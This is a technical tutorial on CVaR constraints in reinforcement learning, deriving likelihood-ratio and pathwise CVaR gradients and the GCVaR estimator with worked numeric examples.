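# Policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms for CVaR-constrained reinforcement learning

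## CVaR constraints and policy gradients: the definitions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment also produces costs, such as a collision, an overheated motor or lost money, and the agent must keep these under a limit while collecting reward. The limit usually applies to the average cost, but one ruinous run in a thousand may barely change that average. A CVaR constraint instead limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over only the worst runs, for example the worst 5%.

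CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave portfolio managers a formula for CVaR that is easy to minimise by computer. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) built training algorithms on the same formula in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, and reported that hardly anyone had yet worked on risk constraints in reinforcement learning. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls CVaR the default choice, whether as a constraint or an objective, in most of the literature on tail risk.

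### The decision process and its costs

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The step also yields a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. One episode under the policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of states, actions, rewards and costs.

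Two totals matter for each trajectory, the cumulative reward $R$ and the cumulative cost $C$:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad C = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Values below 1 give later steps less weight, and with $\gamma = 1$ the totals are plain sums. Chow and colleagues use discounting in their CVaR problem because current costs tend to matter more in finance and marketing. They leave it out of their engineering safety problem because a crash in an hour is as bad as a crash now.

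Ordinary training maximises the expected cumulative reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. The cost $C$ is random because both the agent's actions and the environment's responses involve chance, so the same policy can incur a low cost in one episode and a high cost in the next. To limit the cost to $\ell$, we therefore have to specify which feature of the distribution of $C$ must stay below $\ell$.

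### Three ways to limit a random cost

The oldest choice is the mean: maximise $J(\theta)$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \ell$.

A chance constraint limits how often the cost goes over: $\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$, for some small tail fraction $\varepsilon$ such as 0.05. The same condition has an equivalent form in terms of a quantile. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold at which the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of outcomes begins,

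$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min\{\eta : \mathbb{P}(C > \eta) \le \varepsilon\},$$

and $\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$.

A CVaR constraint requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$, where $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)$ is the mean of the cost $C$ over the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of trajectories and $\ell$ is the limit. At $\varepsilon = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest possible cost.

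Notation differs between papers. Chow and colleagues write $\alpha$ for what is $1-\varepsilon$ here and $\beta$ for the limit, but in their chance constraint $\alpha$ is the limit and $\beta$ is the permitted probability. They also describe CVaR in words as the average of the worst $\alpha$-fraction, although their formula averages over the worst $1-\alpha$. Other papers maximise returns, so they use the lower tail. Everything from here on uses one notation, in which higher costs are worse, $\varepsilon$ is the tail fraction and $\ell$ is the limit.

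Suppose a policy produces ten equally likely cumulative costs: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\ell = 10$.

| Constraint | Condition | Value for the ten costs | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 10$ | 4.6 | Yes |
| Chance | $\mathbb{P}(C > 10) \le 0.2$ | 0.1 | Yes |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(C) \le 10$ | $(8 + 20)/2 = 14$ | No |

The ten costs sum to 46, so their mean is 4.6, less than half the limit of 10. Only 10% of the outcomes exceed the limit, half the permitted 20%. But the worst fifth of the outcomes, 8 and 20, averages 14, which is above the limit and violates the CVaR constraint.

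The example avoids fractions because 20% of ten outcomes is a whole number. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the tail consists of two and a half outcomes. Under the exact definition, the costs 20 and 8 count in full and the cost 5 counts at half weight, so CVaR is $(20 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5 = 12.2$. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this splitting the atom. CVaR is therefore not always "the average of costs above VaR", a shortcut that Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, single out as a popular mistake. Here VaR is 5, and the correct 12.2 lies between the average of the costs of 5 or more, which is 11, and the average of the costs strictly above 5, which is 14. For continuous cost distributions, all three calculations give the same value.

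Counting fractions of an outcome's probability makes CVaR continuous in $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ drops from 0.20 to 0.19, VaR jumps from 5 to 8, while CVaR rises only from 14 to about 14.3.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition takes two stages: find the quantile, then average beyond it. For an algorithm that keeps changing the policy this is awkward, because the quantile moves with every change. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula folds the two stages into one minimisation:

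$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\right\}, \qquad (x)^+ = \max(x, 0).$$

The number $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and $(C-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which a trajectory's cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't.

At $\eta = 3$, four of the ten costs lie above the threshold, with excesses of 1, 2, 5 and 17. These sum to 25, so the expected excess is 2.5 and the formula gives $3 + 2.5/0.2 = 15.5$. At $\eta = 5$, the excesses are 3 and 15, the expected excess is 1.8, and the result is $5 + 1.8/0.2 = 14$. At $\eta = 10$, only the cost of 20 lies above the threshold, with an excess of 10, so the expected excess is 1 and the result is $10 + 1/0.2 = 15$. The lowest of the three results is 14, which is the CVaR, and it occurs when $\eta$ equals the VaR.

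The reason is a balance of two slopes. Raise $\eta$ by a small amount $d$. The first term grows by $d$. Every trajectory whose cost lies above $\eta$ loses $d$ of excess, and the share of such trajectories is $\mathbb{P}(C > \eta)$, so the second term falls by $d\,\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)/\varepsilon$. The slope of the whole expression is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{P}(C > \eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The slope is negative while more than an $\varepsilon$ share of trajectories lies above the threshold $\eta$, so raising $\eta$ lowers the objective until that share falls to $\varepsilon$. Once the share is below $\varepsilon$, the slope is positive and raising $\eta$ increases the objective. The minimum is where the share equals $\varepsilon$, which defines VaR. In the example, the slope is $-1$ between 3 and 4, $-0.5$ from 4 to 5, zero from 5 to 8, and $+0.5$ beyond 8, so every threshold between 5 and 8 gives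 the minimum value of 14. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in the 2002 paper that such flat stretches can occur with discrete costs and that VaR is always the lower end of the stretch. Their first proof assumed a continuous distribution.

Substituting VaR for $\eta$ then shows that the minimum value equals CVaR. The second term becomes the average excess over VaR in the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction, and adding VaR back gives the average cost over that fraction, which here is $5 + (3+15)/2 = 14$.

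For training, the useful consequence is that the minimisation over $\eta$ need not finish before anything else can start. If some threshold brings the bracketed expression down to $\ell$, then CVaR, being the minimum, is at most $\ell$ as well. Chow and colleagues use this to replace the constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$ by

$$\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \le \ell,$$

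with the policy parameters and $\eta$ both free to vary. A poor value of $\eta$ overstates CVaR (15.5 instead of 14 in the example), so it errs on the side of caution. That holds for exact expectations. An estimate from a finite batch of trajectories can still fall short of the true value.

Only part of the convexity that helps optimize CVaR in finance carries over to reinforcement learning. Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is convex in $\eta$ for any cost distribution, so any local minimum in $\eta$ is global. Under suitable conditions it is also convex in the portfolio, which makes it easy to search for the portfolio and threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev warn that this second property relies on a source of randomness that the decision does not influence. A policy does influence which trajectories occur, and the mapping from a neural network's weights to behaviour is not convex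 anyway. The expression therefore remains convex in $\eta$ but not in the policy parameters $\theta$, so Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

### How strict each constraint is

A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\ell$. The average of the worst outcomes can't be lower than the threshold at which they begin, so $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$.

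The formula gives a direct proof too. Let $\eta$ be a threshold at which the constraint above holds. The excess term is never negative, so $\eta \le \ell$. Suppose first that $\eta < \ell$. Every trajectory with cost above $\ell$ has an excess of more than $\ell - \eta$, hence

$$(\ell - \eta)\,\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(\ell - \eta),$$

and dividing by $\ell - \eta$ leaves $\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$. If $\eta = \ell$, the expected excess over $\ell$ has to be zero and no trajectory exceeds the limit at all. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of course slides, runs the argument in the opposite direction: it starts from the chance constraint, bounds the probability with Markov's inequality, optimises the free parameter in the bound, and arrives at CVaR.

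The reverse implication fails, as the ten costs show. If the largest cost rises from 20 to 60, the probability of exceeding 10 is still 0.1 and the mean is 8.6, so the chance and mean constraints still hold, but CVaR rises from 14 to 34. The largest cost can rise to 74 before the mean reaches 10, and a chance constraint alone does not limit it.

A CVaR limit implies the same limit on the mean, because the average of the worst outcomes can't be lower than the average of all outcomes. The mean and chance constraints don't imply each other. Three outcomes of 11 and seven of 0 average 3.3 and exceed 10 with probability 0.3, so the mean constraint holds and the chance constraint fails. One outcome of 200 and nine of 0 average 20 and exceed 10 with probability 0.1, so the mean constraint fails and the chance constraint holds.

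A CVaR constraint can hold even when some trajectories cost more than $\ell$. If the cost of 20 in the example fell to 12, the worst two costs would average exactly 10 and the constraint would hold, although one trajectory in ten would still exceed $\ell$.

Whether CVaR's extra strictness is worthwhile depends on what the costs represent. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, where the size of the excess may carry little information. Sarykalin and colleagues add that VaR estimates are more stable because they don't depend on the size of extreme losses, and that VaR can do better on new data when the model of the tail is poor. For the same reason, however, VaR permits positions with a very small chance of an enormous loss. CVaR seems the better fit when damage grows with cost and the tail data are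 reasonably good.

Some authors arrive at CVaR without caring about the tail average at all. They want a chance constraint, find it intractable, and accept a stricter substitute that is easier to handle. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, construct a general class of such substitutes, each with a set of permitted solutions inside the original one. Tangri and Calliess go a step stricter than CVaR with a condition that needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, and that amounts to

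$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \le \ell.$$

The left side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have. For the ten costs, it is about 15.8. The smallest limits the example policy could meet are therefore 4.6 for the mean, 5 for the chance constraint, 14 for CVaR and 15.8 for the condition of Tangri and Calliess.

### CVaR as an objective and CVaR as a constraint

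Rockafellar and Uryasev originally minimised CVaR itself, and the constraint in their portfolio problem was a floor under the expected return. Much of the reinforcement learning literature likewise treats CVaR as the objective, often the CVaR of the reward, so that the agent maximises its average return over its worst episodes. A CVaR-constrained problem is different:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell.$$

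Suppose one policy has an expected reward of 50 and a CVaR of 9.9, and another has an expected reward of 30 and a CVaR of 4. With a limit of $\ell = 10$, both policies satisfy the constraint, so the solution to the constrained problem is the first policy, which has the higher expected reward. Minimising CVaR gives the second. If every policy had a CVaR above 10, the constrained problem would have no solution, but minimising CVaR would still give the policy with the lowest CVaR.

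The difference also affects training. A constrained learner needs one gradient for the reward, to which every trajectory contributes, and another for the tail of the cost distribution. To balance the two, it usually penalizes violations of the constraint, with an adjustable weight called the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. When the constraint is slack, the tail should have no influence on the policy.

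### The ordinary policy gradient

The algorithms for CVaR constraints modify a method that, in its original form, maximises only the expected reward. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest, and move $\theta$ a small step that way. The obstacle is that the agent can't differentiate through an environment whose equations it doesn't know. A short identity gets around this. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the policy. Then

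$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the function. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the score of the trajectory. It points in the direction that makes the trajectory more probable.

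The probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the starting probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

So the agent can estimate the gradient without knowing the environment's dynamics. It runs $N$ trajectories, multiplies each one's score by its cumulative reward, and averages the products. This average is the likelihood-ratio estimator, and its expected value is the true gradient.

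The estimator is also very noisy. Suppose a task has a single decision between action A, worth 101, and action B, worth 99, and the policy takes A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely and the score is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, so each sample contributes either $+50.5$ or $-49.5$. These average to the correct gradient, 0.5, but their standard deviation is 50. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes 10,000 trajectories.

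Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward, called a baseline, helps a great deal. It leaves the average unchanged because the score has mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the return doesn't change the expected gradient. Probabilities always sum to one, so a change that raises some must lower others by the same total. The gradient of the log-probability therefore has mean zero, and it still does when multiplied by a constant. With $b = 100$ in the example, A contributes $1 \times 0.5$ and B contributes $-1 \times -0.5$, so every sample gives exactly 0.5 and the noise is gone. In real tasks some noise remains, but the weight on a trajectory still reflects whether it did better or worse than usual. The baseline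 can also vary with the state, as long as it doesn't depend on the action the agent takes there.

One source of noise remains. Every action in a trajectory gets the same weight, so a good move at step 3 shares the blame for a blunder at step 90. A critic addresses this. It is a second learned function, trained alongside the policy (the actor), that estimates the value $V(s)$, the expected reward from state $s$ onwards. The ideal weight for an action is its advantage, the expected reward after taking $a$ in $s$ minus $V(s)$, and the gradient becomes

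$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The critic estimates the advantage after a single step as $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the difference between what happened and what it predicted. This difference is also the error signal for training the critic. An actor-critic method can therefore update in the middle of an episode, usually with much less variance. However, errors in the critic's values bias the actor's updates, and more data does not remove this bias until the critic improves.

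The one-step estimate works because expected rewards add up over time. The value of a state is the next reward plus the value of the next state, regardless of what the agent collected earlier. In the CVaR formula, however, the effect of a further cost on the excess $(C-\eta)^+$ depends on the cost accumulated so far. With $\eta = 5$ and no discounting, a further cost of 4 adds nothing to the excess of a trajectory that has accumulated 1, but adds 4 to the excess of one that has accumulated 5, even if both are in the same state.

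## The likelihood-ratio gradient of CVaR

That dependence on past costs makes a critic harder to learn but causes no problem for the likelihood-ratio estimator, which needs only one weight per finished trajectory. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) shows that, for CVaR, this weight is $(C - \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C))/\varepsilon$ for a trajectory in the tail and zero for all others.

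### Differentiating the tail average

Start with the cumulative cost on its own, and suppose that it has a smooth density $f_\theta(c)$ on a bounded range that ends at $c_{\max}$. Write $v_\theta$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)$. CVaR is the average cost above $v_\theta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{v_\theta}^{c_{\max}} c\, f_\theta(c)\, dc.$$

A change in $\theta$ affects this integral in two ways: it alters the density inside, and it moves the lower end. Leibniz's rule for integrals with a moving end gives one term for each effect:

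$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{v_\theta}^{c_{\max}} c\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(c)\, dc \;-\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, v_\theta\, f_\theta(v_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

The last term is a nuisance. It contains the density at the quantile and the gradient of the quantile, and both are hard to estimate from samples. But the tail holds exactly $\varepsilon$ of the probability under every policy, so the integral of the density over the tail is constant and its derivative is zero:

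$$\int_{v_\theta}^{c_{\max}} \nabla_\theta f_\theta(c)\, dc \;-\; f_\theta(v_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta v_\theta = 0.$$

This equation gives $f_\theta(v_\theta)\nabla_\theta v_\theta$ as an integral over the tail. Substituting it above leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{v_\theta}^{c_{\max}} (c - v_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(c)\, dc.$$

The gradient of the quantile no longer appears, and the only remaining effect of the moving boundary is the $-v_\theta$ term. Multiplying and dividing by $f_\theta(c)$, as in the ordinary policy gradient, turns the integral into an expectation of $(C - v_\theta)\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(C)$ over the tail.

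That still isn't usable, because nobody knows the density of the total cost when a neural network acts in an unknown environment. The score of a trajectory, however, is a sum of terms that the agent can compute. Tamar and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which the trajectory's score takes the place of $\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(C)$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(C - \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\;\Big|\; C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\Big].$$

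The steps are the same, except that the edge of the tail is now a surface in the space of trajectories instead of a point on a line. Part of this surface consists of trajectories whose cost is exactly VaR. Any other part lies on the edge of the space of possible trajectories and doesn't move when $\theta$ changes slightly. The cost is constant on the part that moves, so it factors out of the integral, and the boundary term vanishes as before because the tail probability is fixed.

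### The same result from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

There is a shorter proof. Call the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise

$$F(\theta, \eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big].$$

CVaR is the value of $F$ at the best threshold $\eta^*(\theta)$, which shifts when the policy changes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \nabla_\theta F(\theta, \eta^*) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \eta}(\theta, \eta^*)\;\nabla_\theta\, \eta^*(\theta).$$

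At the minimum the slope in $\eta$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and $\eta$ can stay fixed at VaR during the differentiation. This is the envelope theorem. With $\eta$ fixed, $(C-\eta)^+$ is just a number attached to each trajectory, like $R$ in the ordinary policy gradient, and the same logarithm identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\big)^+\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\Big].$$

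For continuous costs this equals the conditional expectation above, since the tail has probability $\varepsilon$.

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, applied the envelope theorem to a different description of CVaR, as the highest mean cost that can be reached by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. Each probability may be multiplied by a factor between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$, provided the total remains one. For the ten costs of the earlier example (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20) with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the largest allowed factor is 5. Applying it to the costs 20 and 8 uses up all the probability and gives a mean of 14, which is the CVaR.

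In this version, VaR enters the gradient as the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, which is unrelated to the penalty weight $\lambda$. The multiplier is the rate at which the maximum would rise if the total probability increased slightly. The extra probability would go to the worst outcome whose probability is still below the cap, and the cost of that outcome is VaR. The argument covers all coherent risk measures, a family defined by four axioms that includes CVaR and the mean.

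### Why the baseline has to be VaR

In the ordinary policy gradient the baseline is optional and any constant will do, because scores average to zero over all trajectories. Over the tail alone they don't. For a fixed threshold $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C \ge v\}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{P}(C \ge v),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge v\}$ is 1 for trajectories that cost at least $v$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the rate at which a change in the policy alters the chance of reaching $v$, and there is no reason for that to be zero.

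Suppose a programmer overlooks this, picks out the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of trajectories and weights each score by the plain cost $C$. With more and more data, that estimate approaches

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) + \frac{v}{\varepsilon}\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{P}(C \ge v), \qquad v = \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) \text{ held fixed.}$$

The extra term favors policy changes that move trajectories below a fixed threshold, but the real threshold changes with the policy. When fewer trajectories lie above it, it drops until an $\varepsilon$ share lies above it again.

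Suppose the ten costs come from a batch of $N = 10$ trajectories, again with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The gradient estimate is a weighted sum of scores, in which a trajectory above the threshold has weight $(C-\eta)/(\varepsilon N) = (C-\eta)/2$.

| Cost of the trajectory | Weight at $\eta = 5$ | Weight at $\eta = 8$ | Naive weight | Naive weight after adding 100 to every cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
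| 0 to 5 (eight trajectories) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 54 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

At $\eta = 5$, the trajectory that cost 20 has five times the weight of the one that cost 8, compared with only 2.5 times under the naive weights. Adding 100 to every cost raises the CVaR of every policy by 100, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. VaR also rises by 100, and the correct weights stay at 1.5 and 7.5. The naive weights rise to 54 and 60, which makes the two trajectories look almost equally bad and the update many times larger.

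The table includes $\eta = 8$ because every threshold from 5 to 8 minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula on this batch, so the sample alone is no basis for choosing between them. An algorithm may subtract a further constant from the weights without changing the expected gradient, as long as it does so for all ten trajectories, including those with weight zero.

Tamar and colleagues show with a small example how large the naive estimate's error can be. In terms of costs, let $C$ be normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Raising $\theta$ shifts the whole distribution, so the true gradient of CVaR is exactly 1. The naive estimate converges to $1 + \theta\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $1 + 0.8\,\theta$. At $\theta = 10$ it is about nine times the true gradient. At $\theta = -3$ it is about $-1.4$, so a step meant to lower CVaR would raise it.

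### GCVaR: estimating the gradient from a batch

The formula contains VaR, which the agent doesn't know. Tamar and colleagues estimate it from the same batch as the gradient, in an algorithm that they call GCVaR:

1. Run $N$ trajectories with the current policy, and record the cost $C_i$ and the score of each.
2. Sort the costs and take the $\lceil \varepsilon N \rceil$-th highest as the estimated quantile $\hat\eta$.
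3. Return
$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\, C_i \ge \hat\eta} (C_i - \hat\eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i).$$

For the ten costs, $\hat\eta$ is the second-highest cost, 8, so the weights are 0 and 6, as in the third column of the table. The trajectory whose cost is the quantile always has weight zero.

To minimise CVaR, the training loop moves $\theta$ a small step against this estimate, draws a new batch and repeats. Tamar and colleagues only optimise CVaR itself, but they say the method is straightforward to extend to a CVaR constraint with standard penalty methods. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) used their formula for the constrained problem.

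GCVaR is consistent, meaning that its output converges to the true gradient with probability one as $N$ grows. It is biased at any finite $N$ because the quantile is also estimated. In the extreme case of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, the worst trajectory sets the quantile, so its excess over the quantile is zero and the algorithm returns zero for every policy and batch.

Larger batches reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. For an exponentially distributed cost with mean $\theta$, the true gradient at $\theta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is $1 + \ln 20$, or about 4.00. The expected output of GCVaR is about 3.28 with 100 trajectories and 3.93 with 1,000, which is 18% and 1.7% too low. Most of the shortfall arises because GCVaR divides by $\varepsilon N$, a count that includes the trajectory at the quantile even though that trajectory contributes nothing.

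In general, Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias is $O(N^{-1/2})$. They compare GCVaR with an unbiased estimator that uses the true VaR. GCVaR places some trajectories on the wrong side of the threshold, but these lie close to it and have very little excess, so the resulting error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. GCVaR also subtracts the sample quantile instead of the true VaR as the baseline for every trajectory in the tail. The typical error of a sample quantile shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, which gives the rate in the theorem.

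The theorem gives only an upper bound, which may be loose. The proof uses the average absolute error of the quantile estimate, so it ignores cancellation between overestimates and underestimates, which can be large. In the exponential example, ten times as many trajectories cut the bias roughly tenfold, rather than by the factor of about three that the bound implies.

Bias matters more to the convergence proof than noise does, because noise averages out over many updates and a persistent bias doesn't. The proof requires the sum of step size times bias over all updates to be finite, and the batches have to keep growing to guarantee this. The growth can be slow. With step size $1/i$ at update $i$, a batch of $(\log i)^4$ trajectories is enough, which is about 2,300 trajectories at update 1,000 and about 36,000 at update 1,000,000. The bound on the bias is then proportional to $1/(\log i)^2$,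 and the sum of $1/(i\,(\log i)^2)$ is finite. Under these conditions $\theta$ converges with probability one to a local optimum of CVaR. Prashanth likewise rules out batches of constant size in his constrained algorithm, because the bias has to disappear in the limit.

### Pathwise gradients, and why they rarely fit

Researchers in finance and simulation had a gradient formula for CVaR before the likelihood-ratio one, and it looks quite different. Hong and Liu (2009), in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk*, write the cost as $C = h(\theta, X)$, where $X$ is random and its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. Their formula is

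$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta}\;\Big|\; C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\right].$$

If an investor holds $\theta$ shares of a stock that loses $X$ per share, plus other assets that lose $Y$, the total loss is $\theta X + Y$ and its derivative in $\theta$ is $X$. The gradient of CVaR is then the average of $X$ over the worst scenarios. The formula has no score, and it has no baseline because adding 100 to every loss doesn't change the derivatives.

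The approach works well where it applies. On a simulated portfolio with a quadratic loss and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Hong and Liu used 5,000 samples to estimate the gradient with a root-mean-square error below 2% of its value. They also maximised the expected return of a 100-asset portfolio under a CVaR constraint, and came within 0.1% of the known optimum with more than 20,000 samples.

The estimated quantile causes less bias here too. It determines which samples are included but doesn't appear in their weights, and the bias shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

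The normal example shows how much less precise the likelihood-ratio method is. With $C = \theta + X$, where $X$ is standard normal, the derivative $\partial C/\partial\theta$ is 1 for every sample, so the pathwise estimate from each tail sample is exact. In the likelihood-ratio formula, a tail sample contributes $X^2$, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Hong and Liu note that pathwise estimators often have lower variance, while likelihood-ratio estimators apply more widely but are often very noisy.

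Reinforcement learning usually needs the wider applicability of the likelihood-ratio method, because the policy determines which trajectories are likely. The alternative is to fix all the random numbers of an episode in advance and differentiate its cost with respect to $\theta$. But if the agent chooses between two actions, a tiny change in $\theta$ nearly always leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally flips it. The cost is then flat in $\theta$ except for sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and averaging these zeros doesn't give the gradient. Hong and Liu's assumptions exclude such jumps. Continuous actions can avoid them, but then the derivative of the cost depends on the derivatives of the environment's dynamics, which the agent typically doesn't know.

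The pathwise form does fit a different kind of risk. In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) consider an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. A fixed set of past data gives a probability distribution over possible environments, and CVaR averages over the worst environments instead of the worst episodes. The policy does not affect that distribution, so the CVaR gradient is the average of the per-environment gradients over the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of environments. Within each environment, the policy still affects which trajectories occur, so each of those gradients needs its own estimator. To prove the gradient formula, Wang and colleagues extend the envelope argument of Tamar, Chow and colleagues from finitely many outcomes to a continuous range.

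### Costs that take only a few values

The first derivation assumes that the cost has a continuous distribution and that VaR changes smoothly with $\theta$. In practice, many costs are counts, such as the number of collisions, and their VaR stays constant over a range of $\theta$ and then jumps.

The simplest case is a cost of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where the policy controls $p$ directly. Its CVaR is $p/\varepsilon$ when $p$ is below $\varepsilon$, and 1 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, VaR is 0, and CVaR is 0.2 and rises with $p$ at a rate of 20. The score of a costly trajectory, which is the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $p$, is $1/p = 100$. The form of the gradient that divides by $\varepsilon$ gives $20 \times 0.01 \times 1 \times 100 = 20$, which matches that rate.

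Averaging over the trajectories above VaR gives 100 instead, which is five times too much, because only 1% of trajectories lie above VaR, not 5%. Tamar, Chow and colleagues give the gradient in this averaged form and state that it also holds for discrete costs. It holds for them only if the average is replaced by a sum over the tail divided by $\varepsilon$. GCVaR divides by $\varepsilon N$, so it does not have this error.

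The gradient also does not depend on how much of an outcome at VaR is counted in the tail. In the ten-cost example with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the cost of 5 gets half weight in CVaR, but its excess over VaR is zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient at any weight.

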